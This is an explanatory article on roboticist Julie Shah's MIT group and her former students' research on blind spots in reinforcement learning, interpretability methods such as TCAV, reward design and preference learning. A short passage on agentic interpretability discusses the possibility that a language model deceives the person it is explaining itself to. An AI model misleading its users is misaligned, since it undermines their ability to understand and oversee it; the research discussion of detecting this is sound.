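# Julie Shah's influence on AI research through her former students

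## Julie Shah's group at MIT and the researchers who trained there

Julie Shah is a roboticist who heads the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She also directs the Interactive Robotics Group, which designs machines to work with people and is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Several of her former graduate students now run their own laboratories or do research in industry. Their subjects include explaining a model's outputs, telling a machine what it should do, and finding out where a team of people and machines will fail.

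Shah took all her degrees at MIT. Brian Williams supervised her doctoral thesis, *Fluid coordination of human-robot teams* (2011), which already dealt with the subject her group later studied. She then worked at Boeing on robots for aerospace manufacturing and returned to MIT as a faculty member in 2011. From 2019 to 2022 she was an associate dean responsible for teaching on the social and ethical side of computing. She became head of department in May 2024 (Gallagher, 2024, *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics*). Graduate students honoured her in 2019 with an MIT award for mentoring.

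The group works on settings where time is short and mistakes have serious consequences: factory floors, surgery, disaster response, and space exploration. It combines artificial intelligence with systems engineering and human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with equipment. MIT's profile *Julie Shah* describes the aim as a robot with the qualities of a good human team member. MIT's description of the group adds that people and robots have different strengths and should together "accomplish what neither can do alone". Been Kim, one of Shah's first doctoral students, used the same words in the opening of her thesis abstract.

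### Former members

The MIT library's records list Shah as the only adviser on seven doctoral theses, by Kim (2015), Gombolay (2017), Ramakrishnan (2019), Unhelkar (2020), Ankit Shah (2021), Sanneman (2023) and Booth (2024). Stefanos Nikolaidis took a master's degree with her. The table gives the titles, with "SM" as MIT's abbreviation for a master of science.

| Name | Role in the group | Degree and year | Thesis | Present post |
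|---|---|---|---|---|
| Been Kim | Doctoral student | PhD, 2015 | *Interactive and interpretable machine learning models for human machine collaboration* | Senior staff research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Matthew Gombolay | Doctoral student | PhD, 2017 | *Human-machine collaborative optimization via apprenticeship scheduling* | Associate professor, Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Ramya Ramakrishnan | Master's, then doctoral student | SM, 2015; PhD, 2019 | *Perturbation training for human-robot teams* (SM); *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (PhD) | Not confirmed |
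| Vaibhav Unhelkar | Doctoral student | PhD, 2020 | *Effective information sharing for human-robot collaboration* | Assistant professor, Rice University |
| Ankit Shah | Doctoral student | PhD, 2021 | *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* | Research scientist, RAI Institute |
| Lindsay Sanneman | Doctoral student | PhD, 2023 | *Transparent Value Alignment* | Not confirmed |
| Serena Booth | Doctoral student | PhD, 2024 | *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* | Assistant professor, Brown University |
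| Stefanos Nikolaidis | Master's student | SM, 2014 | *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* | Associate professor, University of Southern California |

Some of them worked elsewhere before taking these posts. Gombolay first worked at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT defence research centre, where he adapted his thesis work for the US Navy, according to Georgia Tech. Booth was an AI policy fellow in the US Senate from 2023 to 2025 and worked for the committee on banking and housing, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Ankit Shah was a postdoctoral researcher at Brown before he joined what was then The AI Institute, a robotics laboratory, in October 2023, according to The Org's *Ankit Shah*. Kim went to Google's Brain team. The source for her present rank at Google DeepMind is Lessie AI's *Been Kim*, a third-party profile.

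Nikolaidis earned his master's at MIT under Shah with the thesis *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* (2014). His doctorate is from the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the page of his own group, the ICAROS Lab. His doctoral adviser was Siddhartha Srinivasa, whom the Daily Trojan, the student newspaper at Nikolaidis's present university, interviewed for *Humans and robots*. Readers could mistakenly infer that Nikolaidis finished his doctorate at MIT because Occupational Health & Safety's *Human/Robot Cross-Training Touted in MIT Study* (2013) called him a PhD student when it covered his study with Shah on robots and people who train by swapping roles.

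Andi Peng was a doctoral student at MIT who went to work at Anthropic. Shah and Jacob Andreas both co-authored *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) with Peng. Peng is not in the table because a shared paper does not establish who supervised whom.

### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Several of these theses are about machines that learn how to act, which a simple video game can illustrate. In Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to catch it. Three numbers describe the state, which is what researchers call the situation at any moment: the paddle's horizontal position (p), the fruit's horizontal position (f) and the fruit's height. The paddle can move left, move right or stay still.

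In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent plays this game many times, tries different moves, and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. The reward function sets the reward. For Catcher it could be W − |p − f|, where W is the width of the screen, so that the agent gets the most reward when the paddle is directly below the fruit. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a move for every state. A good policy for Catcher is little more than moving towards the fruit.

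Learning from demonstration needs no reward function of this kind. A person does the task, the program records what the person did in each state, and training produces a policy that makes similar choices. The method suits jobs that people do well but would struggle to express as a formula. In *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, for instance, Shah and Shah (2020) used demonstrations to train a robot to set a dinner table.

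With either method, an agent can respond only to what its description of the state contains. None of the three numbers in Catcher records whether the fruit is rotten, so if rotten fruit starts to fall, the agent will move under it with no sign that something may be wrong.

### A study of blind spots

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied this failure in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, which illustrates how the group works. Shah was one of five authors; Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz were at Microsoft Research. Their main example is a car that learns to drive in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the car can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on when it should pull over.

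More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the simulator never contains what the car needs to recognise. Changing the policy does not help much either, because a car that learns to pull over in that state will also pull over on ordinary streets that look identical to it. So the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained a second model to estimate how likely the policy is to go badly wrong in each state. Where the estimate is high, the agent can ask a person what to do.

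Many real situations correspond to one state in the simulator. Let A(s, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in real situation s, and 0 if it is acceptable. A simulator state is a blind spot if A(s, a) = 1 for at least one real situation s that corresponds to it, where a is the action that the agent's policy picks. For example, a state is still a blind spot even if the action is harmless 99 times out of 100, but is unacceptable the other time because of an ambulance that the simulator doesn't represent.

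The evidence comes from an "oracle", someone or something that can see the real situation in full. The oracle can give corrections, stepping in when the agent's action is unacceptable, or demonstrations, doing the task itself while the agent notes where it would have acted differently. Either way, the simulator state receives noisy labels, 1 for trouble and 0 for no trouble. A state may have many 0s only because the ambulance has not come along yet. With demonstrations, the 1s are unreliable too, because a driver may change lanes where the car would have stayed in its own, and both choices may be fine. The oracle can remove these false alarms by reviewing each disagreement after the demonstration, but this takes extra work.

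To turn the labels into a predictor, Ramakrishnan and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They averaged the labels for each state to get a first guess at whether it was a blind spot.
2. From those guesses they estimated how often safe states and blind spots receive each label, then used these error rates to weigh the labels again and improve the guesses. They repeated this until the numbers settled. The procedure is the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979. Where the oracle judged the agent's own actions, they also built in the fact that a safe state never gets a 1.
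3. They trained a classifier (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) to extend the result to states that the oracle had never visited. Blind spots are rare, and a classifier could do well on paper by calling everything safe, so they repeated the examples of blind spots in the training data.
4. They set the cut-off for raising an alarm so that the share of alarms matched the share of blind spots in the data.

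The third step assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. An agent with no concept of an ambulance may still detect an unusually large vehicle. Without such a clue, the method has nothing to generalise from.

The researchers tried this on two games. In their "real" version of Catcher, bad fruit sometimes fell on the right-hand side of the screen, and the agent lost 100 points if it was directly under it. In the real version of FlappyBird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, some pipes were copper. The agent also lost 100 points for flying high near copper pipes, which it could not distinguish from steel ones. In both games the oracle was a program that had learned the real version and could calculate how much worse each action was than the best one. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only large mistakes.

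The predictor's performance depended heavily on where its labels came from. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a predictor misses blind spots or raises false alarms. In Catcher, with a strict oracle that judged the agent's actions in randomly chosen states, the score on unvisited states was 0.99. However, no person would give feedback on random moments of a game, and with more natural forms of feedback the score was between 0.45 and 0.48. With a lenient oracle, the score was 0.52 for corrections, 0.27 for demonstrations, and 0.15 for demonstrations followed by a review.

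The cause was mostly the choice of situations. A skilled player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain almost nothing about what to do near it, which is where the agent will end up. Corrections cover the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to. Better methods of combining the labels can only partly make up for this gap. With demonstrations from a lenient oracle, the Dawid-Skene step did no better than a simple majority vote.

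The researchers then let the agent play and ask the oracle for the right move whenever the predictor raised an alarm. These are the FlappyBird results with a lenient oracle:

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of moves on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| On alarms learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| On alarms learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| On alarms learned from demonstrations with a review | −373 | 5% |
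| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed somewhat more than half of the gap between never asking and always asking, with the agent asking about once every seven moves. That is a good use of the oracle's time, though the agent still lost a lot of points. The fourth row is worrying because the agent did worse there than an agent with no predictor at all. The review had marked the opening states as safe, so the agent stopped asking in them and flew high. The unreviewed demonstrations worked better because their false alarms made the agent cautious.

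All of this feedback came from a simulated oracle that never got tired, missed a mistake or changed its standard, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. Ramakrishnan had worked with real participants before. In the master's thesis, *Perturbation training for human-robot teams* (2015), people and a robot practised variations of a task together, and these teams then scored higher on new variations than teams whose robot used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (2019), covers the blind-spot work and the opposite problem, in which people make mistakes because they have not seen everything that matters. It also covers when a machine should hand control to a person.

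Other former members worked on related problems. Kim worked on explaining models to their users. Booth and Sanneman studied how people tell a machine what to do and how they can check what it has learned. Gombolay and Nikolaidis built teams of people and machines and looked for the conditions under which those teams fail.

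## Explaining a model to the people who use it: Been Kim

Been Kim works on interpretability, the degree to which people can understand why a model produces its outputs. Other former members of Shah's group have worked on parts of this subject. Gombolay ran experiments on explanations in teams, and Booth worked on tools for inspecting behaviour. Kim's thesis under Shah starts with emergency response. Pairs of people planned a rescue in a text chat, and a program used a coded record of the conversation to infer the plan they had agreed on, with 86% accuracy on average. Most of the rest of the thesis is about how a program can present a pattern it has found in data to someone who knows the subject but not machine learning.

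Kim's answer was to use examples. Studies of the fire service had found that skilled decision makers match a new situation to a typical case and do what usually works there.

### The Bayesian Case Model

Programs that sort data into groups often describe each group with a list of probabilities. A topic model might describe a group of recipes as 12% sugar, 10% flour, 7% butter and so on through many more ingredients, and even specialists can find such a list hard to read. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) instead describes each group with a real item from the data, called a prototype, and a short list of the features that matter for the group. For one group of recipes, the prototype was "Generic chili recipe" and the important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

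The model is an account of how the data could have arisen:

1. For each group, pick one item from the data as the prototype.
2. For each feature, toss a weighted coin to decide whether it matters for the group.
3. Give every possible value of a feature the same weight, λ. If the feature matters, raise the weight of the prototype's value to λ(1 + c), where c is a large number. The weights determine how likely each value is.
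4. Build each item by choosing a group for each of its features and drawing a value from that group's probabilities. One item can therefore mix several groups.

Members of a group usually match its prototype on the features that matter and vary freely on the others. For example, suppose a set of cartoon faces comes in three colours, with λ = 1 and c = 50, and one group's prototype is green. If colour matters for that group, green has a weight of 51 and the other two colours have a weight of 1 each, so on average 96% of the colours drawn from the group are green. If colour does not matter, the weights are equal and each colour has a one in three chance.

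The data contain only the finished items, so the program has to infer the groups, prototypes and marked features from them. It starts with a random guess and redraws one value at a time, favouring values that fit the data and the rest of the current guess, until the results settle. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance.

The researchers found that the easier-to-read groups were no less accurate. On handwritten digits, a classifier that used the new model's groups was right 77% of the time after training on 70 examples of each digit. With groups from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model, it was right 76% of the time on the full dataset.

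The researchers then tested whether people understood the groups. Each of 24 participants saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six groups. The researchers represented each group by its prototype's ingredients in half of the questions and by an equally long list of LDA's top ingredients in the other half. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA, and took about 32 seconds per question with either. The comparison was reasonably fair to LDA, because the researchers reran LDA until its groups were easy to recognise.

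The thesis gives the same figures and makes clear that participants saw the prototypes without their names or the marked features. The result is good evidence for using real examples, but the experiment did not test whether marking the important features helps. Participants expressed no preference for either display, so they apparently did not notice that they did better with one of them, and a survey alone would not have shown the difference.

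### Letting users change the groups

There is often more than one good way to group the same data. Coloured shapes can be grouped by colour or by shape, and only the user knows which is more useful. Kim therefore built an interactive version in which the user can mark a feature as important or unimportant, or make a different item the prototype. The user also states how confident they are in each choice. If they are very confident, the program keeps the choice and regroups the data around it. If they are only somewhat confident, the program treats the choice as more probable but can still reject it if it doesn't fit the data, and then reports the conflict.

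In one test, 24 people rated how well the groups matched what they wanted, and the ratings rose in all eight conditions. This is weak evidence, because the program had started from an arbitrary choice among equally good groupings and people could keep making changes until they were satisfied. In a second study with a harder comparison, twelve teachers of introductory Python explored 554 student solutions with both the interactive tool and one that could only regroup them at random. They strongly agreed that the interactive tool was better for seeing how the solutions varied. However, the recipe experiment had shown that opinions like these can differ from performance.

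### Cynthia Rudin and Finale Doshi-Velez

In the acknowledgements, Kim thanks Shah for her influence on "my perspectives, my work and my values". Kim also credits Cynthia Rudin, who taught Kim's first course as a doctoral student, with inspiring the work on interpretable models. Rudin sat on the thesis committee and co-wrote the paper on the Bayesian Case Model. That paper cites several of Rudin's earlier papers on classifiers, so Rudin was already working on the subject when Kim took it up.

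Finale Doshi-Velez was a reader of Kim's thesis. She, Kim and Shah wrote *Mind the Gap* (2015), on choosing features that people can interpret. She and Kim also wrote *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Kim still cites the 2017 paper for its argument that researchers should measure whether an explanation helps someone do a task.

### Concept activation vectors

The Bayesian Case Model was designed to be readable, but someone who already has a neural network that works well may not want to replace it. At Google, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a method for interpreting such networks, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

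A neural network processes a picture in a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the activations. Individually these numbers mean little to a person. TCAV looks for a direction among them that corresponds to a concept such as "striped", and then measures whether that direction matters for an output such as "zebra":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one case 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
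2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear boundary between the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction straight across the boundary towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation rises. If S is positive, a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.
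5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.8, 0.6). For a picture with ∇h = (2, −1), S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the picture counts. For one with ∇h = (−1, 0.5), S = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so it does not. If 70 of 100 zebra pictures count, the TCAV score is 0.70. The score depends only on the sign of S, so 70 pictures with small positive values give the same result as 70 with large ones.

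A score of 0.70 can be luck, because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction, and a meaningless direction can score that high. The opposite direction would score 0.30, so the average over many random directions should be about 0.5. The researchers therefore fitted the boundary many times, typically 500, with fresh random pictures each time, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. "Dotted" failed this test as a concept for zebras in a layer where it had scored high. But with so many runs, even a small difference will pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, an average of 0.53 is statistically significant, though the difference hardly matters in practice.

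In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, and "female" for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. The researchers then tried it on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease (grade 1), the model responded to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV cannot make that change, but it showed the doctor a plausible reason for the error.

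### Objections to concept methods

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of a chess study that Kim co-wrote, summarises several criticisms of methods like TCAV. One is that different sets of examples for the same concept can lead to inconsistent conclusions. The 500 runs do not solve this, because they change the random pictures but keep the same striped ones. The TCAV paper illustrates how much the examples matter. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. Someone who thought of "CEO" as a job would misread a score based on that vector.

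Critics also doubt that a concept always corresponds to a single direction, or that the direction matches what people mean by the word. Schut and colleagues answer the first doubt by saying that linear methods have found a wide range of complex concepts in many kinds of networks, though they accept that these methods may miss others. I know of no equally good answer to the second doubt.

The results also depend on which layer is tested. In the image classifiers, textures influenced the result in earlier layers, while race had a stronger influence near the output. An analyst who looks at only one layer could miss either. The TCAV researchers reported results for every layer of one of the networks, so readers can see the differences but must decide which layer's results to rely on.

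Despite these problems, researchers now commonly use directions in activations to work with language models. They use probes to detect a concept and steering vectors to push the output towards it. Kim has been sceptical about how much this has achieved. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) ask why the safety teams at leading laboratories were not using these methods if researchers had already found high-level concepts of safety inside models.

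### Tests of saliency maps

Kim co-wrote several papers that cast doubt on saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation that highlights the pixels with the most effect on a classifier's output. In one, Julius Adebayo, Kim and others found that maps from a network with randomised parameters can look much like maps from the trained network. In another, Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Kim and others found that a meaningless change to the data, such as adding a constant to every input, can change the map considerably.

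Kim and colleagues also tested the maps on people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which were wrong. By removing the captions, they could check whether a network relied on the picture or the text. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores closely matched how much the networks actually relied on each. But the participants did not interpret TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show whether people would read them correctly.

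Hewitt and colleagues later suggested another interpretation of Adebayo's result, which is that the maps of trained and random networks may differ in ways that people and existing measures cannot detect. Even if they do, this is little help to a user who has to interpret the map.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, but Kim's later work looks for new ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network nevertheless contained many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the network for concepts that people did not yet have.

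They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had searched. They then looked for a direction in the activations along which values were consistently higher for the chosen line, or consistently lower if the plan was to avoid something. This gave them candidate concepts without human labels.

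Most candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it improved on positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of those left because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates.

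Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

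The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They also note that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers had checked for a similar general effect in the program by training it on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

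The concepts were also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero trades its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. The researchers could explain the moves, but struggled to say exactly what this position had in common with others that illustrated the same concept.

### New words and models that explain themselves

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for such concepts. If a researcher labels a pattern in a network "sentiment", people can easily assume that it matches the human idea, whereas an unfamiliar word reminds them that it may not. One objection is that a long description in ordinary language would do. Hewitt and colleagues answer that this would be like describing a house every time instead of using the word "house".

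Their method adds an invented word to a language model and trains only the numbers that represent that word. The rest of the model stays the same, so anyone who leaves the word out of a prompt gets the original model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, though the word for long answers moved it only 36% of the way.

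They then asked the model what the new words meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the effect was the same. On average the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, but this varied a lot. A word trained to make the model use "like" more often worked fully, but its description closed only 32% of the gap.

Oddly, one of the synonyms that the model gave for its single-sentence word was "lack", which does not mean "brief" to a person. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the answers of a different Google model. A description can therefore pass this test because it works on the model, even if it would mislead a human reader.

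In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues go further and propose that the model act as a teacher. Over a long conversation, it would track what the user knows and choose its explanations accordingly. Their examples, such as a chess program that sets puzzles just beyond a player's current ability, are hypothetical.

A model could mislead the person it is teaching. Kim and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, and that researchers should use this period to learn from the models. They think examining a model's internals is probably safer if the model may be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering part of the network while the model explains the effect, then checking whether the explanation fits.

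Such conversations would be harder to test than the recipe groups because each user's replies would change the explanation, whereas every participant in the recipe experiment saw a fixed display. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could replace people in some tests, but still want to measure results such as whether developers find faults faster.

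## Stating what a machine should do and checking that it understood: Serena Booth and Lindsay Sanneman

Kim's methods explain trained models. Serena Booth and Lindsay Sanneman worked on the steps before and after training. In her thesis, Booth divides these steps into four: people specify a behaviour, inspect the result, form a mental model of how the system behaves, and revise the specification. A specification is any statement of what a machine should do, such as a reward function, a set of preferences or an instruction.

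### Writing rewards by trial and error

The most faithful reward for a task is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that rarely succeeds by accident learns little from this, so people add rewards for intermediate steps, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

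The researchers studied this practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water is in another, with walls between some of the squares. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

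Thirty people with reinforcement learning experience each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Most were graduate students, and all came from four US research universities. Each was paid $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best. Every available algorithm could learn from the exact reward, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is, but 97% of participants added rewards for other things.

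To check a reward, the researchers calculated the best policy for it and measured how long that policy kept the agent from being hungry. Of the 30 rewards, 25 did as well as the exact reward when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

### A reward that keeps the agent at the water

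One of these rewards came from a participant labelled P25:

| State | P25's reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the best state has the highest number and the worst state has the lowest. To see why with a simplified calculation, suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in P25's version of the grid.

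- If the agent stays at the water, it is always hungry. On average it spends ten steps not thirsty and then one step thirsty before it drinks. That earns 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 over 11 steps, or about 0.18 a step.
- If it travels to eat, then at best it walks nine steps without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks nine steps back hungry and thirsty. That earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step.

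The figure for travelling is an overestimate, because the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without becoming thirsty, and otherwise has to turn back without eating. The calculation also leaves out discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight. With food three steps away, travelling earns roughly 0.3 a step even after allowing for interrupted trips, so someone who tested the reward only with food nearby would see nothing wrong.

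The researchers traced such errors to the way people chose their numbers. Most participants (83%) scored each state by how good it is to be in. A reinforcement learner adds the scores up, so a small reward it can collect forever may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them, P23, warned that an agent might pile up rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that failed for this reason when the food was in the opposite corner.

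### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one learning algorithm but badly with others. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in at least the easiest layouts, they retrained agents on every reward using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, an agent trained on an early reward from participant P20 was not hungry for about 28 steps per episode during training, compared with 0.2 steps for P20's final reward.

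The threshold for "clearly" in the 68% figure was only four steps in an episode of 200. The test also ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen, although participants were competing to get the best result with that algorithm. The result shows that their rewards transferred poorly, but not that they chose badly.

The simulations are stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Comparing two algorithms using a single reward can therefore be misleading, because the reward may suit one of them better.

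These results come from one small world with a known right answer, which most real tasks do not have, so the percentages do not apply to other tasks. Still, choosing four numbers for a grid this small is among the easiest reward design problems.

Shah wrote the study with Booth, Brad Knox, Scott Niekum, Peter Stone and Alessandro Allievi. The last four had affiliations that included the University of Texas at Austin and the engineering company Bosch, and Booth listed both alongside MIT. Knox had come to the subject separately. On the Future of Life Institute's page about him, he recalls being hired to work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and becoming interested in how researchers tell such a car what people want. In 2015, Knox and Stone had found that non-experts who train agents with feedback largely ignore how rewards add up. The 2023 study extended this finding to experts.

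### What people mean by a preference

People can compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, instead of writing numbers. A program can then fit a reward to their choices. Developers use this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. It depends on an assumption about how people choose, usually that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

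Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Booth was a co-author and Shah was not. Their measure is regret, the amount of future reward that the agent's choices threw away. In a world without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the agent can still collect from a state.

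Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B two steps away. The agent loses two points in each clip, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for A and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for B. With regret in place of points, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, which is much closer to what most people would choose.

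The researchers proved that if people's choices follow the regret model, unlimited data is enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model has no such guarantee. They also collected real preferences in a grid world, where the regret model predicted people's choices better and generally produced better policies.

One objection is that people can only judge decisions this way if they know what a good decision looks like, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when people lack expertise. Luck is also a difficulty, because someone might prefer a clip in which a foolish gamble pays off. The researchers suspect that training or interface design could push people towards judging either the decision or the outcome.

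Together with the reward-design study, this suggests that people look ahead when they compare clips but often don't when they choose numerical rewards. The standard algorithms misinterpret both the comparisons and the rewards.

### Searching for revealing examples

People usually inspect a trained model on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training. A mistake the model rarely makes on those examples is easy to miss. Ramakrishnan's blind-spot method relied on an oracle to point out such mistakes. In *Bayes-TrEx* (2020), Booth, Zhou, Ankit Shah and Julie Shah instead search for inputs that produce a chosen behaviour.

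The search works as follows:

1. Choose a source of realistic inputs, such as a set of rules for arranging objects in a picture.
2. Choose a target for the classifier's confidence. To look for mistakes, leave spheres out of the pictures and ask for 100% confidence that there is one.
3. Start with an input from the source and keep making small changes, favouring inputs that are both realistic and close to the target.

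Inputs that match the target exactly can be too rare to find, so the method also gives weight to inputs that come close, which helps guide the search toward the target. The weight is exp(−(c − t)²/2σ²), where c is the classifier's confidence, t is the target and σ is 0.05. With a target of 1, a confidence of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.61, and a confidence of 0.80 gets 0.0003.

In one picture that contained only cubes and cylinders, the classifier predicted a sphere with 97.1% confidence. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder. These maps can be unreliable, but removing the cylinder cut the confidence to 0.1%, which is stronger evidence that the cylinder caused the mistake. The researchers also looked for confident mistakes in the ordinary test sets, but found few, and most of those were mislabelled examples.

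The results are only as realistic as the source of inputs. The search can also fail. With handwritten digits, it never found an image that the classifier rated equally likely to be a 0 or a 7. And because the search targets mistakes, finding one does not show how common that mistake is.

Someone who sees a few such examples still has to work out how the system behaves in general. Booth compared the methods researchers use to teach people about agents with theories from cognitive science, and found that the methods use some of the theories but could make more use of them. One suggestion is to show people counterexamples of what the agent could have done instead. The thesis only speculates about the last part, which is helping people revise their specifications.

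### Transparent value alignment

Sanneman's thesis deals more directly with revision. In value alignment research, a machine infers a person's goals from demonstrations, corrections or other interaction, but the person often cannot see what it has inferred. In what Sanneman calls transparent value alignment, the machine also explains its current estimate of the reward, so that the person can find the gaps and adjust their teaching. For example, a search-and-rescue robot might have learned to value speed but not to avoid unstable walls. Its behaviour would not reveal this gap until it met such a wall, but an explanation of its reward could reveal it earlier.

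Sanneman and Shah had set out this reasoning in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they tested the explanations in experiments with people, comparing many ways of describing a reward and varying the number of features in it.

Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Telling people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of it increased their workload. The next best approach was abstraction, which replaces details with a simpler summary. In the complex settings it also reduced workload, and people rated it more highly. In later experiments in the thesis, the right abstraction depended on the task and the user.

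These experiments measured understanding, workload and opinion. They support the first half of Sanneman's argument, that an explanation can show people what a machine has inferred. They did not test the second half, that people who understand the gaps will teach the machine better.

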